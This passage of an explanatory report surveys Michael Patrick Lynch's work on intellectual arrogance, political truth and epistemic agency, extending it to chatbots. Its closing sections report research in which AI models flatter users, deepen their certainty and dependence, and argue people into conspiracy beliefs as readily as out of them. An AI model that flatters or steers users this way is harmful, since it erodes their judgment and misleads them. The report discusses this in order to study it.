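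In the 2023 chapter, Lynch argues that statements carry a "political meaning" beyond their literal one, and that speakers cannot choose it. In 2020, Americans on both sides took the claim that masks reduce infections as a point in favour of mask mandates, so some opponents of mandates disputed the evidence. If Maria tells her fellow campaigners that the increase would reduce some people's working hours, they may think she is siding with the employers. This makes the effect harder for her to talk about than to calculate, so she needs friends who will let her raise it.

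### Whether humility weakens conviction in practice

Michael Hannon and Ian James Kidd agree with Lynch that a person can be both humble and committed, but they doubt that this is as easy as he and many psychologists suggest. Humble people are more willing to seek out opponents, and the political scientist Diana Mutz found that people who mix with opponents become more tolerant but take less part in politics. Humble people may also empathise more, and the philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that it's difficult to take someone's perspective without coming to find it somewhat appropriate. Hannon and Kidd reply that one can understand why a colleague is angry without thinking she should be.

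Hannon and Kidd's most serious challenge concerns how confident anyone should be about politics. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi. Americans' opinions on abortion, climate change, immigration, gay marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action and business regulation tend to fall into two sets, although the issues have little to do with each other. Suppose each of a partisan's eight opinions has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The chance that all eight are right is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. A humble partisan should notice this and become less sure of the whole set, even without knowing which opinions are wrong.

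The issues may not be independent, since someone with sound views about equality might get several of them right for the same reason. But even if Joshi is broadly correct, Lynch can answer that a conviction is not a belief, so Maria may be only 70% sure that a higher minimum wage will help and still campaign for it wholeheartedly. This answer is awkward for Lynch because he spends much of the 2023 chapter warning about people who commit themselves to claims they don't believe, such as the claim that Donald Trump won in 2020. He needs to distinguish the two cases. He could reasonably say that Maria acts on the best evidence she has and would say, if asked, how strong it is, while the people he worries about treat evidence with contempt.

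Surveys conflict on whether humbler people hold weaker political views. According to Hannon and Kidd, Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann found no difference in strength between humbler people's views and those of others. But when Shauna Bowes and colleagues asked people to rate the strength of their political beliefs from 0 to 100, those who were humbler about politics held weaker and less certain beliefs. Results on hostility are more consistent. Humbler people feel less animosity towards the other party and are less likely to disparage its members' character or competence. These are correlations, though, and people who don't much dislike their opponents may find it easier to be humble about them.

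Lynch has helped to test whether humility can be taught. In the summer of 2016, he, Ben Meagher of Franklin & Marshall College and several Connecticut colleagues ran a small study, which he described in *Democracy and Disagreement* (2016) and again in *Saving Civility* (2018). Students took a philosophy course on divisive ethical questions. One group also learned about implicit bias, humility and open-mindedness, and did group work to practise what they had learned. By the end, these students held stronger convictions than before and were more willing to defend them, while the other students' convictions had weakened. The trained students also rated one another as much humbler than the other students rated one another.

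Lynch took this as a sign that humility and conviction can grow together, though he said the research was at an early stage. He gives no figures for the size of the changes, and the ratings came from students judging people they had just worked with. If the course had produced a small tribe, one would also expect its members to become surer of their opinions and think better of one another. Ratings from students outside the group would help show which explanation is right.

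### Who has to be humble

Some readers will suspect that humility puts whichever side adopts it at a disadvantage. Lynch concedes in Big Questions Online that many voters see openness to the other side as weakness and punish it. Mutz's findings add to this worry by suggesting that listening to opponents can lower turnout. Two parties with 1,000 supporters each and a turnout of 60% would tie at 600 votes. If one party's supporters started listening to their opponents and their turnout slipped to 57%, that party would lose by 600 votes to 570.

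Lynch told UConn Today that it's a mistake to think only arrogance can beat arrogance. He points to Abraham Lincoln, who gave political rivals seats in his cabinet and still had enough conviction to lead the country into war. Lincoln shows that a leader can combine humility with conviction, though he had already won his election when he appointed his rivals. Mutz's explanation supports Lynch better. She thinks people with friends on both sides withdraw from politics mainly to avoid awkwardness, and much less because they doubt their views. If so, they could keep listening and still vote, since they can vote without telling anyone.

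The call for humility may also be hardest on people whom others already disbelieve. *The Puzzle of Humility and Disparity* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2021) describes a researcher who planned to study humility. The women in his lab remarked that humility was exactly what white men needed more of, implying that the oppressed do not. Lynch agrees up to a point. Asked whether someone can be too humble, he said that systematically oppressed people may need to be intellectually bold, "even arrogant", to counteract the effects of their surroundings.

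He concedes more than he needs to. By his own account, a black woman who insists on what she knows about racism is confident, not arrogant, so he needn't recommend arrogance to her. Whitcomb and his colleagues handle this better in their 2015 paper. They describe a woman whom others belittled throughout her childhood and who now underrates her abilities. They say she lacks proper pride, not humility, and can gain pride without losing humility. They also note that a woman in a male-dominated profession may have to care about her status because she and her family depend on it, and that she can still be humble. This answers the objection to humility as an ideal. It does less to address how people use the word, since a manager can tell a junior employee to show some humility and the employee can't easily say it back.

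In a blurb on the publisher's page, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions that the book discusses whether we have to listen to neo-Nazis. Lynch's definition of humility doesn't seem to require it. Humble people think that others could improve their view of the world, but they don't have to think that every person could improve every part of it. Someone who has read about the Holocaust doesn't need to reconsider whether it happened every time a denier asks. He might still learn from a neo-Nazi how the movement recruits lonely teenagers, or talk to one in the hope of getting him to leave it.

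This reply raises a problem, because tribal arrogance also begins with deciding that certain people have nothing to teach. To be different, the dismissal must rest on evidence and stay limited to the subject in dispute. A historian who refuses to debate a Holocaust denier can cite the evidence for the gas chambers, and her refusal covers only that subject. If she also ignored whatever people who vote like the denier said about farming, schools or their own lives, she would be doing what Lynch warns against.

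### What Lynch proposes

The last chapter starts from Socrates, who questioned people about things they were sure they understood, such as courage, until they found they could not explain them. Lynch wants citizens to question their own convictions in the same way. The studies of explanatory depth give this some support, but they dealt with everyday devices, and people may react differently when questioning a belief they are proud of.

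Lynch takes from Dewey the ideas that democratic citizens owe each other respect and need habits of reflection. Dewey also thought curiosity vital to democracy, and Lynch told UConn Today that this is why the press and education need protection and investment. He explains the connection in the 2023 chapter. Reporters check a story with more than one source, teachers use accurate textbooks, and judges step aside from cases in which they have an interest. Such rules let people who disagree about nearly everything pursue the truth by shared means. Lynch compares a political lie as big as the claim that the election was stolen to a football player running into the stands and claiming a touchdown. If the player owns the field and can make the game go on as though he had scored, both teams learn that the rules no longer count, even if nobody believes him.

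Lynch also asks readers to accept that believing something doesn't make it true, and that something can be true even if no one believes it. Humility depends on this seemingly obvious point. If truth were whatever one's group agreed on, the group could never be wrong, and outsiders could not correct it. Lynch therefore says, in a passage Kirkus quotes, that humble people treat "truth, not just agreement, as a goal of inquiry".

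In the UConn Today interview, Lynch makes more practical suggestions, including that people read stories before sharing them and that platforms stop encouraging users to react only with emojis. He thinks the government might help most by running a public campaign to explain how the internet makes money and why it shows different people different things. The Humility and Conviction project held summer institutes for high school teachers, offered a free online course, and worked with public institutions and community groups in Hartford to practise discussing divisive issues. It also funded ten research teams to study questions such as how to design comment sections for better dialogue and how members of Congress could talk more usefully with constituents.

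### What reviewers thought

The National Council of Teachers of English gave the book its Orwell Award for similar reasons. The citation, in *George Orwell Award Previous Recipients*, praises Lynch for treating honesty in public language as a matter of everyday conversation as well as speeches. Chad Comello, in Booklist, called the book accessible and "admirably concise". Gouran credited it with "considerable intellectual merit" and thought readers with little background in philosophy could follow it.

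The Kirkus reviewer found the argument cogent but worried that its academic approach would put off the readers who most need it. Kurkowski, who warmly admires the book, makes a similar point without complaint when she describes its audience as people open to questioning their assumptions. This problem follows from Lynch's theory, because arrogant people think they need no help from others, including help from a book.

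Gouran complains that Lynch does not say what carrying out his recommendations would involve or who should lead the effort. Gouran himself guesses that the ideas will spread through schools and universities. A harsher review on the aggregator site Book Marks calls the book a "well-intentioned but flawed polemic". The reviewer says that Lynch never makes clear what would follow if everyone became humble, and that the book ends in an obscure meditation on truth, much like other vague works of political philosophy from the Trump years.

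The remark about truth is unfair, given how much of the case for humility rests on truth. The charge of vagueness is largely right. According to the contents page in Barnes & Noble's listing, the final chapter runs about thirty pages and its section on intellectual humility about five. Lynch does name particular measures, but he doesn't say which matter most, what they would cost or how anyone could tell whether they had worked, and he himself expects users to turn better reaction buttons into another way of cheering. A philosopher can fairly leave the running of schools and platforms to others, but his vagueness about how an arrogant person becomes less arrogant is harder to excuse, because he argues that attitudes divide Americans more than poor reasoning does. His most revealing answer came when UConn Today asked when he last had his mind changed in an argument. He said it was the last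 time he argued with his wife, who changes his mind all the time, and he takes this as evidence of how much trust and respect matter in learning to listen. He gives no comparable account of how strangers who despise each other might come to that kind of trust.

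## From social media to chatbots in Lynch's later work

Lynch worried about easy answers before he wrote about arrogance. In *The Internet of Us* (2016), he argued that people with instant access to information know more but understand less. His website presents this as a paradox in which people process information faster than before but reason and think less. He returns to the same idea in his recent remarks on AI.

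### Knowing, understanding and epistemic agency

People can know a fact by getting it from a reliable source. To understand it, in Lynch's sense, they also have to grasp how it depends on other facts. Suppose a man's bread fails to rise, and he reads on his phone that very hot water killed the yeast. He knows what went wrong. If he also understands it, he can work out that cooler water would have saved the loaf and that more kneading would not. He can probably deal with the next failure without his phone.

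In a 2017 paper, *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, Lynch argues that coming to understand something is a creative act. A teacher can tell a student a fact, but the student has to see for herself how it fits with other facts. If he is right, people can't gain understanding just by downloading information, even from a good source.

Lynch illustrates the danger with "neuromedia", an imaginary device that puts a smartphone's powers directly into the brain. After people have used it for a few generations, a disaster cuts them off from the network, and they are as helpless as if they had gone blind. The story is less decisive than it looks, since people who lost their libraries or glasses would be in trouble too, and that is no reason to read less. Lynch should worry instead that the people in the story have given up every other way of finding things out.

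Lynch calls what they have lost epistemic agency, a person's control over, and responsibility for, how they form and revise beliefs. He and the philosopher Hanna Gunn examined how the internet affects it in a 2021 chapter, which Lynch's CV lists as *Internet Epistemology and Epistemic Agency*. Two neighbours might both believe, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. One has read the inspector's findings and would change her mind if a later inspection cleared the bridge, while the other believes it because alarming posts about the bridge kept appearing in his feed. Only she is in a position to notice if the bridge is repaired.

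### Truth in politics

Lynch's next book, *On Truth in Politics: Why Democracy Demands It* (2025), opens its argument with an imaginary people called the Twitbookians. As Shaliakhina explains in *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns*, a review for the Review of Democracy, they unknowingly follow one rule, which is to say only what allies will approve of and enemies will condemn. They sincerely believe they go by facts and evidence.

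Suppose a Twitbookian town has to decide whether its river is safe to swim in. If the factory upstream belongs to a supporter of the Blue party, the Blues will say the water is clean and the Reds will say it is filthy. A vote would then show only how many Blues and Reds live in the town.

In 2019 Lynch argued that people share news mainly to express feeling and loyalty. The Twitbookians do this with all their political talk. Lynch connects them to real politics through the idea of "political meaning" from his 2023 chapter. His example in the new book is "critical race theory", an academic name for the study of racism in law and social structures. According to Shaliakhina, Lynch describes how the activist Christopher Rufo detached the term from that meaning and helped make it a slogan. People could then denounce or defend it without having any view about legal scholarship.

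Lynch thinks a society becomes less democratic the more it resembles the Twitbookians, because citizens need truth to criticise the powerful. A protester who says that the police beat a prisoner is claiming that it happened, regardless of what the police chief says or how many people support him. Lynch writes that people who stop speaking truth to power "speak power to power". If nobody cares whether the beating happened, the protest is just another display of loyalty to a side.

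Some philosophers have thought that democracy is better off with less talk of truth. John Rawls wanted politics in a diverse society to rest on principles that all citizens could accept, whether or not they agreed on what was true. Richard Rorty thought that if people looked after democracy, truth would look after itself. In *Truth over Democracy or Democracy over Truth?*, Lynch (2024) suggests that Rorty and the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend distrusted objective truth partly because they feared the idea was anti-democratic, since someone who claims to possess the truth may also claim the right to rule.

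That fear is close to the complaint in *Know-It-All Society*, and Lynch gives the same answer in both books. He argues that a ruler or a majority can be wrong only if truth exists.

### What makes a political claim true

In the second half of the book, Lynch asks what could make a political claim true. He rejects the view that we discover political truths the way we discover facts about rocks, because justice and rights depend partly on human practices. He also rejects the view that whatever the majority votes for is true, because a dissenter would then have nothing to appeal to.

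Lynch takes his alternative, "concordance", from the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Roughly, a political claim is true if it belongs to a vision of social life that is consistent and keeps fitting the facts outside politics, such as those about climate, disease and human well-being. A defence of slavery that relied on the supposed inferiority of the enslaved would fail this test however popular it was, because facts about human abilities contradict it.

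In 3:16 AM's *Michael Lynch*, the philosopher Walter Horn agrees with Lynch's politics but rejects nearly all of this theory. He thinks a statement is true if it corresponds to the world, whether it is about politics or the weather. For example, an election either was rigged or wasn't. "Taxes should be lower" may be a moral claim or a claim about what would benefit people. Either would be hard to assess, but Horn says this only makes the truth hard to know and doesn't call for a second kind of truth. He also points out that a claim might survive every test people could ever devise and still be false.

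Horn is right about the rigged election, and Lynch's own case against political lies is stronger if the vote count is a plain fact, like whether it is raining. Concordance has more to offer on taxes, where it is hard to say what in the world a true "should" would correspond to. But it may not help anyone decide whether taxes should be lower. In *The elusiveness of concordance*, Wyatt (2026), who has edited a collection on truth with Lynch, argues that people cannot discover whether a political claim is concordant by checking it against Lynch's conditions, so the notion is useless for finding out which claims are true. This objection leaves open whether concordance correctly describes political truth.

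Horn also objects to the idea that democracy requires a concern for truth. He says Lynch makes this true by definition, counting a country as democratic only if its citizens deliberate respectfully and try to get things right. For Horn, democracy is self-government, in which the government treats people equally and tries to give them what they ask for. If the people are cruel or stupid, they will probably get cruel or stupid policies, but the country will still be a democracy. He adds that knowledge is useful under any kind of government. A kindly dictator who consulted well-informed subjects would rule better, but that would not make the government democratic.

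This is a serious objection to Lynch's definition, but Horn's view leaves room for a more modest claim. People get what they ask for only if someone counts their votes honestly and the losers accept the count. If an election ends 52,000 to 48,000 and both parties are Twitbookians, the losers will call it a fraud and the winners will call it fair, and each would say the opposite if the numbers were reversed. Even a minimal democracy therefore needs enough people who care what the count was. Horn grants that a causal argument of this kind is somewhat plausible, though he doubts it is quite right, and he complains that Lynch doesn't make it.

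### A remedy for institutions under attack

Lynch's last chapter is about threats to truth. One is the grand, shameless lie, which powerful people tell to show that they can. Another is what he calls "epistemic colonization", in which those in power exclude some people's experience from what counts as knowledge, for example by banning schools from teaching the history of racism. To counter these threats, he proposes a massive investment in epistemic infrastructure, the institutions through which a society finds things out and passes them on. He wants good education for everyone, regardless of wealth, as well as independent journalism and the responsible use of AI.

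Capps (2025), in a review of *On Truth in Politics*, calls Lynch's case for the connection between truth and democracy "pretty convincing". Shaliakhina also finds Lynch's diagnosis convincing, but not his remedy. She says that protecting science and teaching people to handle AI remain aspirations, and that Lynch never addresses what to do when the institutions he relies on "are being deliberately dismantled".

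Gouran made a similar complaint about the 2019 book, but the gap matters more here. In 2019 Lynch was mainly asking citizens to change their attitudes, which they can start doing on their own. A public investment needs a government willing to make it, and governments that tell shameless lies have good reason to cut funding to the institutions that would expose them. Private money can replace some of that funding, as the Templeton Foundation's grant did for Lynch's own project on humility, but no foundation can run a country's schools. Lynch needs to say which institutions could survive under a hostile government, and who would defend them.

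### What Lynch has said about AI

That list of investments includes AI, which Lynch has discussed mostly in talks. His CV from September 2024 includes the epistemology of AI among his specialities, but none of the 77 articles and chapters it lists has AI in its title. It also lists the talk "Truth, AI and the Epistemic Condition", which he gave in Valencia and Copenhagen in 2023 and at the University of Iowa and Florida Atlantic University in 2024.

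The fullest record is of a later talk, "AI, Rights, and Epistemic Agency", which Lynch gave at Connecticut on 9 October 2025. The talk, about twenty minutes long, was released in May 2026 as "The Oracle of Chatbot", an episode of the University of Connecticut Humanities Institute's podcast *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About AI?* (2025). According to the institute's summary, Lynch starts from the human capacity to make life plans, take on projects and make decisions, which he regards as the foundation of human rights and agency. He then turns to epistemic agency, described in the summary as the capacity to know about the world, a simpler account than the one in his written work. A chatbot can be a tool that extends this capacity, but Lynch thinks matters become much more complicated once chatbots are no longer just tools. He concludes that their effect on epistemic agency is the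 most pressing question about the spread of AI, and that people will have to balance the wish to know more against the loss of understanding.

Murray (2025), who reported on the event in *AI Across the Atlantic*, quotes Lynch's explanation of that loss. Lynch says people become less reflective and creative as they trust AI more unquestioningly and rely on it more to figure things out. In his words, "We know more facts; but we understand less."

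An example shows how planning and understanding connect. Rosa is thinking of leaving her shop job to train as a nurse. If she asks a chatbot how long the course takes and what nurses earn, and weighs the answers against what she wants, it has helped her to plan. If she asks whether she should do it and just follows the answer, she has a plan but doesn't know the reasons for it. When the hospital near her closes a year later, she can't tell whether the plan still makes sense. She can ask the chatbot again, and it may well give good advice, but Lynch's concern would be that less and less of the plan is hers.

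One could reply that people have always deferred to doctors, lawyers and relatives without losing control of their lives. Lynch can't object to deference as such, because he wants citizens to trust reliable institutions. He could say that patients know roughly how doctors train and who can revoke their licences, whereas few people know why a chatbot gave a particular answer. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many people consider AI systems "black boxes" and treats as an open question when beliefs based on their output are justified. Patients also consult doctors only about health, while many people could come to ask one chatbot about everything.

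Better chatbots would not remove Lynch's worry. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (2026), Angjelin Hila of the University of Texas discusses mathematical proofs that an AI has written and a computer has checked. Mathematicians can rely completely on such a proof even if nobody understands why the theorem is true. The AI supplies the best possible kind of knowledge, but someone still has to work out why the theorem holds.

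But AI need not reduce understanding. A student can ask a chatbot to explain the same proof line by line, object when a step seems wrong, and end up understanding it better than she would have from a textbook. Lynch's remark allows for this, since he blames unquestioning trust. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out how many people use chatbots in each way. In *Beyond Tools*, Chen (2025) doubts that the effect on understanding depends only on the user, and argues that AI systems in education are more like infrastructure than neutral tools, because they alter the conditions in which people can exercise epistemic agency at all. A school that replaced its library with a chatbot would make it harder for even a careful student to check an answer.

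Lynch says on his university page that he is "currently worrying about how AI is undermining human understanding" and writing a book about Dewey. He seems not to have published an essay on AI in 2026, but he joined a podcast discussion that May about whether a chatbot can care about anyone. His July keynote at the AAP 2026 Conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, was about historical truth and George Orwell.

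### From the feed to the private conversation

Lynch has not published a comparison of chatbots with the social media he criticised in 2019, so the comparison in this report extends his theory and may not reflect his own view.

The idea of Google-knowing applies most easily to chatbots. A search engine returns a page of competing links, while a chatbot usually gives one fluent answer, so users have even less occasion to ask where it came from. Expressivism about sharing applies poorly to private chats, which offer no allies to please or likes to collect. A Twitbookian alone with a chatbot would have no reason to follow the rule, though he might still post the conversation afterwards if it made his enemies look foolish.

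In 2019 Lynch worried about arrogant people, who think they have nothing to learn from anyone. The person in his 2025 talk has the opposite fault and accepts too much. But a user can have both faults if he defers to a chatbot that keeps telling him he is right.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering model or one more likely to disagree. Those who were flattered became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again.

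Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The agreeable chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence. People thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one very biased.

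Lynch's account of arrogance would predict inflated self-regard, growing certainty and a readiness to dismiss whoever disagrees, and all three appeared here without a tribe. The cause of the certainty fits his account less well. Rathje and colleagues traced it mainly to the one-sided facts the chatbot supplied, while the flattery mostly explained why people enjoyed the conversation. That suggests many participants became surer because they had heard more evidence for their side, a more ordinary mistake than the confusion of ego with truth that Lynch describes.

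Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) used a chatbot for the opposite purpose in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. The researchers had told the model to answer some participants' evidence and argue against their theories, while the others talked to it about something unrelated. Among those who argued with the model, belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. Someone who had rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64, which is a real change, but they would still believe the theory. More than a quarter of those who argued with the model dropped below the midpoint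 of the scale.

These results are a problem for Lynch's claim that evidence becomes irrelevant once a belief is part of who someone is. Belief fell even among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world. Lynch could reply that evidence loses its force mainly when other people are watching, and that people find it easier to give way to a machine because it belongs to no tribe and won't gloat. That would be a sensible amendment, but the machine alone can't explain the results. In a later experiment by Esther Boissin, Costello and others, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Evidence that addresses a person's own reasons seems to matter more, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found that the conversations largely stopped working when they told the model to persuade people without evidence.

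None of this shows that the participants understood more afterward. They may have trusted the chatbot about the strength of steel at high temperatures much as they once trusted a video about the collapse of the twin towers. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported experiments with 2,724 people in which GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory that the person was unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and people liked it better when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

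A participant in such a conversation could not easily tell which instructions the model had received. That is a better reason for Lynch's worry about epistemic agency than anything in the surviving summary of his talk, because whoever sets up the chatbot largely decides which way people's beliefs move. Costello, Pennycook and Rand evidently see the danger as well as the promise. In *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), they and 27 co-authors warn that AI threatens humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.
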